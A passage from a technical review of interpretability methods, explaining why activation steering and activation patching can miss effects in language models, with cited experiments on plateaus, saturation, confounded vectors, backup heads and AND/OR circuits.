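They also recommend repeating the trained patch while holding attention weights fixed. The table gives the results of this check for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with effects as shares of the total effect.

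| Site | DAS | Whole-state reference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | Mostly excess; fixing attention removes 89% of the DAS effect |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | No evidence that the network uses this site |

The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't establish whether a direction represents the intended concept. Patching the residual-stream direction found by Makelov and colleagues also had a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). Yet there is good independent evidence for that direction, since its cosine with the direction that most changes the Name Movers' attention is 0.78. The third step doesn't prove that a site is unused either, because whole-state patching can miss a state that the model uses, as a later section explains.

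### Why many vectors can steer alike

A steering vector that changes the output as intended isn't necessarily the model's own direction for the concept, because many different vectors produce the same change. On a single prompt, the first-order effect of adding a vector v is g·v, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Adding any vector orthogonal to g to v leaves this effect unchanged. If the activation has 4,096 dimensions, the effect on one prompt constrains v in only one dimension and leaves 4,095 free. Testing more prompts and outcomes constrains v further, but only in as many dimensions as their gradients span.

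*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends the argument to all logits at once. For a small coefficient c, adding cv to the activation changes the logits by about cJv, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. For this to hold in general, Jv₀ must be zero on every prompt, and such a vector may not exist. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected. The argument is more convincing for a narrow measure, such as politeness, than for the model's full output.

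The experiments support this narrower version. Venkatesh and Kurapath built difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, then added random vectors at right angles to them. Classifiers rated the texts generated with and without the random addition almost the same, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. But when the random vector was as long as the steering vector, adding it moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as far as steering itself had. The original and combined vectors therefore had similar effects on the traits but not on the output as a whole.

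They also compared each mean difference with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with each gave trait scores that differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This is informative only if both vectors changed the scores from their unsteered values, since two vectors with no effect would also give similar scores. In another test, steering with and without the added vector gave larger differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations, for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these differences to the classifiers' high variance, but more variance should make a difference measured in standard deviations smaller.

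Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors, described earlier, are a clearer example. They pointed in quite different directions, yet each could control refusal, so successful steering gives no reason to think that the model naturally uses one of them rather than the others.

A difference-of-means vector is distinctive because real inputs with and without the property differ along it on average. This follows from the activations used to build the vector, not from the steering result. Showing that the model uses those differences requires a test such as directional patching, with whole-state patching as a reference.

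A null result from steering has a similar limit. It extends to other vectors, including the direction the model uses, only if their differences from the tested vector don't affect the measured output.

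## Why steering can fail on something the model uses

If steering doesn't change a model's answers, the model may not use the concept. But the steering strength, the prompts, the site, the vector, averaging over inputs or later computation could also have hidden an effect. Each of these causes leaves evidence that wouldn't appear if the model simply didn't use the concept.

### Small doses that later layers damp

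Later layers often respond very little to a small change in an activation, a pattern researchers call an *activation plateau*. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions of activation space in which the output hardly changes, separated by boundaries where it changes sharply. The regions became more distinct with training and in larger models.

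The post *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* studied plateaus in GPT-2 Large using pairs of texts that differ only in their last token. It gradually moved that token's early activation from its value in one text to its value in the other. For some pairs, the output changed steadily. For others, it stayed close to the first text's output (the plateau), then switched abruptly to the second's. The plateau was flatter and the switch sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

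On a plateau the gradient is close to zero, so a small steering vector does almost nothing even if a larger one in the same direction would change the answer. The size needed depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations towards various directions and measured the change near the end of the network. The most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones, so a vector large enough to steer one concept may be far too small for another.

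They also found that difference-of-means directions got past the plateau more easily than mixtures of two such directions in all six models they tested. Random directions had no such advantage over their mixtures. The advantage was small, though. Based on their typical fitted curve, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions would need a step only about 5% larger than either direction alone, so a slightly contaminated vector is unlikely to fail just because of this effect.

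The steps that visibly steered the text were large. At layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, the examples used rotations of 20° towards "female" and 30° towards "poverty", which move the activation by about 35% and 52% of its length.

A plateau can't explain every null result. If the model naturally uses a direction, then on some inputs the differences that real text produces must be large enough to get past the plateau. Damping is therefore a good explanation for a null result at a tenth of the natural gap, but if the test includes those inputs, it is a poor one at the full gap or twice the gap.

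You can check for damping by plotting the change in a late layer's activations against the dose, for the steering vector and for random vectors of the same length. A curve that stays flat and then rises suggests that the effect of the smaller doses was damped before it reached that layer. If the late activations change a lot while the answer stays the same, damping isn't why steering failed.

### Large doses that break the text

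When steering fails, a larger dose may help, or it may make the text incoherent before the concept appears. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered prose between calm and stormy seas, using vectors between 5% and 50% as long as the average activation. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high doses, but high doses also made the text less coherent.

The usable range of steering strengths varies with the behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), the source of the rise and fall in persona steering described earlier, tested 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie did worst, and their quality collapsed early as steering strength increased. They scored 51.4 out of 100 with steering and 89.1 when the prompt asked for the person. The model could evidently imitate these people, so the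 weak steering result is weak evidence about what it knows or can use.

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge that isn't already active. Their results fit this explanation, but also the simpler one that a single constant vector is a poor summary of a whole person.

Steering every vector at the same strength can also hide effects. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that weak boosts had little effect, strong ones made the text incoherent, and the threshold differed for each vector. When they used one boost for all vectors, some produced gibberish while others were still too weak.

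To find out whether any dose works, researchers can raise it for each vector separately until the text becomes incoherent, scoring the concept and coherence separately at every step. If the text becomes incoherent before the concept score changes, no dose works for that vector at that site. This is a limit of the intervention, and it leaves open whether smaller natural differences matter. Directional patching can test those differences without an oversized change to the activations.

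### Saturation

Suppose a later unit reads the value x along the steering direction and outputs min(x, 1). The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Typical inputs have x = 0 without the property and x = 1 with it, so the unit uses the direction. The table shows what happens when we add or subtract 0.5.

| Starting value x | Output before | Change after adding 0.5 | Change after subtracting 0.5 |
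|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

At x = 1, adding the vector has no effect at any dose, but subtracting even a small amount does. At x = 1.4, subtracting 0.3 also has no effect, because x is still above 1. Someone who only added the vector, and only to inputs that already had the property, would get a null result even though the model uses the direction.

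Real models show similar asymmetries. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a 2024 finding by Lindsey that removing a sparse autoencoder feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling it, although both change the activation by the same amount, in opposite directions. Weakening the feature had almost as strong an effect as removing it. Saturation would explain why doubling did so little, but this comparison alone can't establish it. In the sea-prose experiment, too, calm passages turned stormy easily, but stormy ones were harder to calm.

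The outcome measure can saturate even when the activation doesn't. In one experiment from the first section, no unsteered answer was truthful, so steering towards falsehood could not reduce the number of truthful answers. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* notes that comparisons of slopes become unreliable near such a limit, and instead compares the doses that different contexts need for the same effect.

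Researchers can also be too quick to attribute a small effect to a ceiling. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a gender vector raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012, which Billa attributes to a starting probability of about 0.4. Something else probably limited the vector, because a probability of 0.4 can still rise by 0.6, and probabilities near one half respond strongly to changes in the logit.

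We can check for saturation by adding and subtracting the vector on inputs with and without the property, and measuring a logit difference rather than only counting answers. If saturation caused the null result, we expect an effect in some of these four combinations, but if the model doesn't use the direction, we expect none.

### Adding the vector at the wrong site

A vector has no effect if it is added after every component that could use it has read the activation. This can happen at a late layer, or at a token position that later heads no longer attend to. In the film reviews described earlier, patching the verb had lost most of its effect by layer 10 because the information had moved elsewhere.

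A vector can also come too early, before the model has put the concept into a form that the vector can affect. Billa tried to predict when this happens, using concepts whose answers are single tokens, such as the country completing "Paris is the capital of". The study measured two quantities at each layer:

- *Linear accessibility*, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens, applied to that layer's activation, ranks the right token first.
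- A_mlp is the same share after a small trained network has adjusted the activation.

Billa used them to divide concepts and layers into three regimes.

| A_mlp | A_lin | Billa's interpretation | Prediction for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The activation doesn't yet represent the concept | No method works |
| High | Low | The concept is present but not lined up with the output | A difference of means fails, though nonlinear methods may work |
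| High | High | The concept is lined up with the output | A difference of means works |

Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest A_lin at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. For example, continents had a peak A_lin of about 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, which had a peak below 0.05, the rise was typically under 0.01.

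A_lin also helped to choose which layer to steer. When Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris in Gemma-2-2B, the vector worked at layer 22, where A_lin was 0.20, but not at layer 13, where it was zero. In the same model, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin gave at least 99.7% of the best available effect for four of five broader groups of questions. For the fifth, geography, it gave only 0.1%, as A_lin peaked at layer 25 but steering worked best at layer 22.

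The middle layers of Gemma-2-2B are the most useful part of the study for judging a null result. A_lin was zero up to layer 15 for all five groups of questions, and steering in the middle layers had little or no effect. Yet for three of the groups (sequences, geography and arithmetic), A_mlp had passed 0.5 by layer 11, and the model answered 60–78% of those questions correctly. Information needed for those answers must therefore have passed through the middle layers. In another test, a logistic-regression probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, although steering at early layers didn't change the answer.

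The correlations are high partly because many concepts had almost no linear accessibility and almost no steering effect. Among concepts with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three other models. Accessibility and steering effects also both increase with depth, and when Billa controlled for layer, the correlation across layers in Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

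A_lin is also closely related to the outcome it predicts. Near the end of the network, adding a vector d changes the logits by roughly what the model's output step produces from d alone, so a vector that directly favours the token "Paris" raises the probability of "Paris". This explains why A_lin predicts one-token answers, but the explanation is weaker for vectors that act through many later layers, such as those for refusal.

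The boundaries between the regimes are therefore less firm than they appear in the table. Nadaf's experiments, described in the first section, included cases where steering worked although the logit lens failed at every layer. The claim that no method works in the first regime is also too strong. Steering can work even when the activation doesn't already represent the concept, because the added vector can supply the missing information. Low accessibility at a site is a reason to distrust a null result there, but it doesn't guarantee that steering will fail.

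A better check is to patch the whole state at each site in a sweep over layers and positions. If patching has an effect at a site where steering has none, the choice of site does not explain why steering failed.

### A vector that misses the concept

Even at the right site and dose, steering can fail because the mean difference is a poor estimate of the direction the model uses. The contrasting inputs may differ in something besides the concept, the sample may be small, or the concept may need more than one direction.

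A mean difference can include a confound, such as an unrelated difference in style. Suppose the part along the concept has length 1 and the part along style, at right angles to it, has length 3. The total length is √10, or about 3.2, so rescaling the vector to length 1 leaves only 0.32 along the concept and 0.95 along style. We then steer the concept at less than a third of the stated strength, and the style change may break the text before the concept has an effect. A confound can also push the answer the opposite way and cancel the concept's effect entirely.

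One way to check whether a confound caused the failure is to rebuild the vector from inputs balanced for the suspected difference and steer again. If only the balanced vector has an effect, that suggests the confound was the reason the first one failed. If both vectors fail, that confound wasn't the reason.

*Sampling noise.* With paired inputs, let v be the true mean difference, and let s be the typical distance of individual differences from v, as a multiple of its length. With n pairs, the noise in the estimate has a typical length of s‖v‖/√n, and the cosine between the estimate and v is about

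1/√(1 + s²/n).

If s is 1.5, the cosine is about 0.83 with 5 pairs and above 0.99 with 250. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) observed the same pattern in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Vectors built from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 had cosines above 0.99 with one another.

Noise alone rarely removes the whole effect. On average, the noisy vector still contains all of v, so at a given coefficient it has the same first-order effect as v. The effect shrinks only if the researcher fixes the vector's total length, and in this example a cosine of 0.83 would leave most of it. The more serious problem is that the random part may disrupt the text at a smaller coefficient than v alone would. This fits Bas and Novak's results for a vegan persona, where vectors built from more examples tolerated larger coefficients. Researchers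 can check for noise by building the vector separately from each half of the data and measuring the cosine between the two.

*Curved or multidimensional concepts.* Suppose activations with a property lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those without it at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both means are (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero, although a later layer could read the property perfectly by comparing the absolute values of the two coordinates. In a real sample, noise would make the difference slightly nonzero, and rescaling it to a standard length would give a random direction. Braun suspects that a milder form of this mismatch between a constant vector and a nonlinear representation makes many behaviours hard to steer. A nonlinear probe that succeeds where a linear one fails is a warning sign of this problem. If patching the whole state has an effect, the site matters even though the mean difference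 doesn't capture why.

### When a weak probe warns of a weak direction

If activations with and without a behaviour overlap heavily along a direction, that direction may be a poor estimate of what the model uses. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* by removing directions rather than adding them. They asked models factual questions, then objected to correct answers with remarks such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A model *flipped* if it switched to a wrong answer and *held* if it kept the right one.

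For each question on which a model had both held and flipped, under different objections, they subtracted its mean activation before holding from its mean before flipping. They averaged these differences over questions to get the direction. To measure how well it separated the two outcomes, they left out one question at a time, rebuilt the direction from the rest and scored the question they had left out. They had decided in advance to call a direction usable if it had an AUROC of at least 0.70 and did better than directions built from shuffled labels.

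None of the five models with at most 3 billion parameters had a usable direction, but all three larger models did. The next test projected the direction out at every layer in three models and measured flips on new questions.

| Model | AUROC | Flips before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 [−5.9, +2.1] |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 [−2.0, +4.8] |
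| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 [−8.3, −1.2] |

Removing the strongest direction reduced flips by about a quarter, and removing the two weaker ones had no detected effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction separates the outcomes, not its statistical significance, predicts whether the model uses it. The direction in the smallest model had also done better than its shuffled controls.

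Three models are too few to establish that rule, and the result for the smallest is ambiguous. Its interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, the same as in Qwen2.5-7B. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error of that difference, so the data don't show that removal worked better in one model than in the other. The result for Llama is more informative because its interval excludes a 4.8-point reduction, but 13% of Llama's responses fell into repetitive loops, with or without the removal.

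The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each question appeared once with each type of objection, such as an appeal to an expert or an expression of distress. Whenever a model both flipped and held on a question, the two outcomes followed different types of objection. To check for this confound, Aamir and Bin Adil built a separate direction within each type. These had cosines of 0.28 to 0.81 with the main direction, so wording probably accounts for at most part of it.

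One suggested follow-up is to add the direction, because if removing a direction reduces flipping, adding it should increase flipping. Saturation could break this symmetry even if the model uses the direction.

Low separation is a good reason to improve a vector before interpreting a null result. It doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since the model may represent it along another direction. Steering can also fail when separation is high. For example, Billa's probes were accurate at layers where steering didn't work.

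### Opposite effects that cancel

A vector can strongly affect individual inputs while its average effect is near zero, as in the earlier example with "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Tan and colleagues drew attention to this variability in 2024. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), a review that Tan co-wrote, summarises the findings. Difference-of-means steering worked for some behaviours but failed for many others at every layer and strength tested. For some concepts, it had the opposite of the intended effect. Spurious biases partly explained why a vector worked on some inputs and not others.

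Other steering methods have similar failures. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors in up to 36 models and found little or no benefit in many of them, even after searching every layer. A thorough search makes the dose and layer less likely explanations for a null result, but a poor vector or effects that cancel could still explain it.

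Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues measured the effect of steering on individual inputs, using the 36 behaviours and the Llama-2 model described earlier. On average, steering moved the logit difference in the intended direction, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of inputs. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Two properties of the training activations predicted these differences:

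- *Directional agreement* is the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. It is close to 1 when every pair differs in nearly the same way.
- *Separability* is the distance between the two class means along the steering vector, divided by the spread within the classes.

Behaviours with higher agreement or separability had larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. This makes sense, because when the differences point in many directions, their mean describes few of them well. However, more than one vector can work. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that steered about equally well, even though the cosines between them were as low as 0.07.

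Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours. The gap between positive and negative examples had a correlation of only −0.045 with the steered trait score. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Bas and Novak didn't divide the gap by the spread, and they compared it with the final trait score rather than the change that steering caused. They also scored free text in a different model. Their result shows that a large gap isn't enough, but it doesn't directly test agreement or separability.

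Both predictors leave out how later layers respond, which is why the "larger than" example could show high agreement but no steering effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* adds that these measures can't explain why the same vector works in one context and fails in another, because they are the same in both. Low agreement therefore predicts an unreliable vector better than high agreement predicts a good one.

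In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this variability is unavoidable. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Any steering vector therefore includes parts of other concepts, which can help on one input and interfere on another. In their theory, we can tell from the activation difference how large this extra part is, but not whether it will help. If they are right, a more accurate average vector won't make steering reliable on every input.

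To tell whether a vector's effects cancel across inputs or the vector is irrelevant, researchers can compare its effects on individual inputs with those of random vectors of the same length. An irrelevant vector also changes each logit difference slightly, and moves about half of them the wrong way, so finding that 50% move the wrong way is not by itself evidence of cancellation. Effects much larger than those of random vectors are better evidence. The best evidence is that a known feature of the input, such as whether it says "smaller than" or "larger than", predicts the sign of the effect on new inputs.

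### Later computation that undoes the change

Later layers may also counteract a vector after it has taken effect. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the perturbation's component along the added vector shrank over later layers, and the activations became more similar to those of the unperturbed run. The paper gives this as one reason why vectors added at late layers failed to change the output. But a vector added late passes through fewer layers that could shrink it, so a more natural explanation is that too little computation remained for it to affect the output. The shrinkage could also mean that later layers converted the information into another form rather than removing it.

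McKenzie and colleagues studied a more visible correction, which models make while writing. They asked models to explain everyday subjects and boosted an unrelated feature throughout the answer. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the boost was still active.

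A response counted as a recovery if, according to a judge model, it explicitly started again and its last attempt was better than its first. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, and the four smaller models in less than 1%. The 70B model's rate was 3.6% with vectors built from contrasting texts instead of sparse autoencoder features. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained such a restart.

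The off-topic text itself seems to trigger most restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic beginning, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% under steering. After a correction, the steered text stayed on topic better than the preceding words alone could explain, so some resistance to steering may continue after the restart.

Explicit recovery can explain very little of a null steering result. Even if every recovery had completely undone the steering, a recovery rate of 3.8% would reduce the average effect by only about 4%, turning a 60-point drop in relevance into a 58-point drop. Steering had a large effect in this experiment, where first attempts scored about 26 out of 100 and unsteered answers scored around 90. Recovery during writing also can't affect a test that measures one logit difference before the model has written anything.

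McKenzie and colleagues didn't count silent corrections, so their rate doesn't limit how common those are. They also measured it with vectors unrelated to the prompt, at strengths chosen to disrupt the answer, and a model might respond differently to a subtle change. Scoring the beginning of the response separately from the end can help detect correction during writing. An effect that appears early and then fades suggests correction. If there was no effect to correct, neither part should show one.

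To detect correction within a single run, researchers can track how the output of each later layer changes. If the outputs oppose the added vector more than they oppose random vectors of the same length, this suggests active compensation. Other components may also take over the function of the one the researcher changed, which can hide effects in patching experiments too.

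## Why patching can fail on a state the model uses

Patching avoids several problems that can make steering miss an effect. The copied activation has a natural size, and it keeps the details of the source input that a mean difference averages away. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared patching and steering on 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered wrongly. Replacing the last token's state at layer 27 with the state from a matched question corrected 57% of the answers, while the equivalent change along a single mean direction corrected 19%. States from randomly chosen questions corrected 31%, presumably because almost any disruption can flip a yes-or-no answer. Only about 26 of the 57 percentage points therefore depended on copying the right state.

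A patch changes one part of the model while the rest keeps running on the base prompt, and the rest can hide the patch's effect.

### AND and OR circuits

A *circuit* is a set of components that together perform a task. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. In an AND circuit, C is active only if both A and B are. In an OR circuit, C is active if either is. Suppose A and B are active (1) on the clean prompt and inactive (0) on the corrupted one. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, and noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run.

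| Patch | A | B | Output with AND | Output with OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, no patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising one component at a time misses both inputs of an AND circuit, and noising one at a time misses both inputs of an OR circuit. Either method detects C, the component that combines the two inputs.

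AND circuits arise whenever one step needs the result of another. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the head's output does not restore "Prize", because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Someone who only used denoising would find the neuron but miss the head.

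The remedy is to patch in both directions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the two directions to sort the connections between components. Connections found only by noising belong to AND circuits, those found only by denoising belong to OR circuits, and those found by both are additive, meaning their contributions add up. Chen and colleagues checked this sorting in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. The OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically joined different functions. The sorting works only if both directions select about the same number of connections, since a mismatch puts some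 additive connections in the wrong group.

Most real components fall somewhere between these types. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) measures where a component falls by its *interaction*, its noising effect minus its denoising effect. Both effects are counted as positive when the clean activation helps. The interaction is +1 for A in the AND circuit, −1 for A in the OR circuit, and 0 when contributions simply add.

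In one experiment, researchers patched every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts, using corrupted prompts that repeated no name. Denoising one of the Name Movers raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, but noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. Nine heads that help to detect and locate the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine were among the top 26 of 144 heads under noising, but only one was under denoising. A researcher who patched in only one direction and applied a cutoff would have reported a null result for heads that rank among the most important in the other direction.

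### Several causes that are each enough

Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* if it has several causes and each would have been enough alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so removing one throw at a time would show no effect from either.

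Two neurons could each push a later unit close to its maximum. If both were active, noising either one would change the unit very little, although noising both would switch it off. Denoising can reveal this kind of OR circuit. Mueller generalises this approach to cases without a matched prompt pair, recommending that we reduce a component's activation where it is high and also raise it where it is low.

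It is unclear how common exact overdetermination is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that contributions usually add, so each has a measurable effect. The OR connections in GPT-2 small come close, but each still has a small effect. Even additive contributions can look overdetermined if the researcher counts only changed answers.

### Patching and removal depend on different quantities

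*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* describes the role of redundancy exactly in a simplified model, where each component adds to a score and the score's sign determines the answer. If a component contributes c_b on the base prompt and c_s on the source prompt, patching it changes the base score by c_s − c_b, and removing it changes that score by −c_b. Since c_s can take any value, the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other.

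An earlier section gave a case in which patching either of two components flipped the answer and removing either did not. Removing a component can also flip the answer when patching it does not. Suppose the model answers "false" when the score is negative and "true" when it is positive. Three interchangeable components each contribute −0.5 on a false base statement and 1.5 on a true source statement. A fourth contributes −2 on both, and the rest of the model contributes 2.5 on both. The base score is then −1 and the source score is 5.

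| Component | Base score after patching | Base score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| One of the three | 1 | −0.5 |
| All three | 5 | 0.5 |
| The fourth | −1 | 1 |

As in the earlier case, each of the three is sufficient but none is necessary. The model can't give the right answer without the fourth component, but patching it has no effect because its contribution is the same on both prompts. To detect it by patching, we would need a source prompt on which its contribution differs.

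The result also depends on the base prompt. If the true statement is the base, patching one of the three components lowers the score only from 5 to 3, and the answer stays "true". One patch changes the score by 2 in either direction, so these additive components behave like an OR circuit only when we count answers instead of measuring the score.

The paper reports a similar difference between patching and removal in a small transformer trained on an artificial lookup task. Patching the output of one MLP flipped 85% of answers, and in the median case moved the score slightly further than switching the whole prompt did. Removing the same signal from the MLP's weights still left 57% of answers correct. In the simplified model, this difference can occur without a repair mechanism, although researchers often attribute it to one.

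### Backup components

If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, philosophers call the case *preemption*. In a language model, Billy's rock corresponds to a backup component, which contributes more after a researcher disturbs another component.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this pattern the Hydra effect. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at the last token with its value from other prompts. They measured each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

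Replacing an attention layer's output often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a component directly contributes 2 to the logit, replacing it would then lower the logit by only about 0.6. An effect 0.3 times as large takes about 11 times as many prompts to detect with the same reliability, if the spread between prompts stays the same. It is also much less likely to change the model's answer. This compensation was incomplete on average at every layer after the 13th, so a sensitive test would usually detect an effect.

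GPT-2 small has a well-studied set of backup heads for its Name Movers. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three Name Movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

One way to expose such compensation is to remove the main components and then test every other component again. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their effects grew after the Name Movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also proved that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component.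 The other way is to hold the backups at their original outputs while removing the main components, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

Both methods must start from a set of main components, which a researcher with a null result may not have. Denoising can help find these components, as it did for the Name Mover that noising nearly missed. The ranking was also much less accurate elsewhere, with an average rank correlation with measured repair of only 0.12 across 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism.

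The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement (λ = 1) to their value on its opposite (λ = −1). At each step, they measured the contribution E of individual directions in later layers and fitted a line:

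E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 directions, and negative for 52 of those. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 *counterweights* because they contribute more to the verdict as the main signal weakens. They chose the directions for their links to words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate steps not used in the fit, and there was no sign of a threshold at which compensation began. The GPT-2 small results are consistent with gradual compensation, since the backups' contribution grew as Gong and colleagues removed more Name Movers.

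If other components compensate in proportion to the change a patch makes, a smaller patch won't avoid the compensation. It is part of the model's ordinary computation, so the patch correctly measures how little the output changes when this one component changes. But we can't conclude from a small effect that the component contributes nothing.

### Patching sets of components

When several components may share a job, we can patch them together. There are too many possible sets to test them all, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads alone, so researchers need a reason to group particular components. A shared function is a good reason, because Chen and colleagues found OR connections among components with similar functions.

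Heads with similar functions aren't always redundant, though. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers, and three of them had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were also patched. Another backup head, which resembles them less, had an effect that grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers were also patched.

Patching a larger set isn't always a more sensitive test either. Noising the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the output toward the right name when the circuit is intact and away from it when the circuit is corrupted. Reporting the effects of several nested sets is therefore safer than reporting only the effect of the largest.

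### Effects that stop partway along a chain

Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to show that dependence need not pass along a causal chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depended on the ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder. But the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

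The boulder has two opposite effects, since it endangers the hiker and prompts the hiker to duck. McGrath and colleagues describe a network with the same structure, in which one component adds x to the output and a later component reads x and adds −x. Patching x changes what the later component does, but the output stays at zero.

*Path patching* can separate the two effects. An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the site, while path patching sends the patched value to only one chosen component. In this network, patching the direct path to the output would show the effect of x, and patching the path through the later component would show the effect of −x.

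Another remedy is to measure the intermediate step itself. An earlier analysis of how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists found a feature in the fourth layer's attention output that promotes the next item in a sequence. It found nothing that fed into this feature, because it kept only features that affected the final prediction. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activation as the outcome and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers in any order, to features for increasing sequences.

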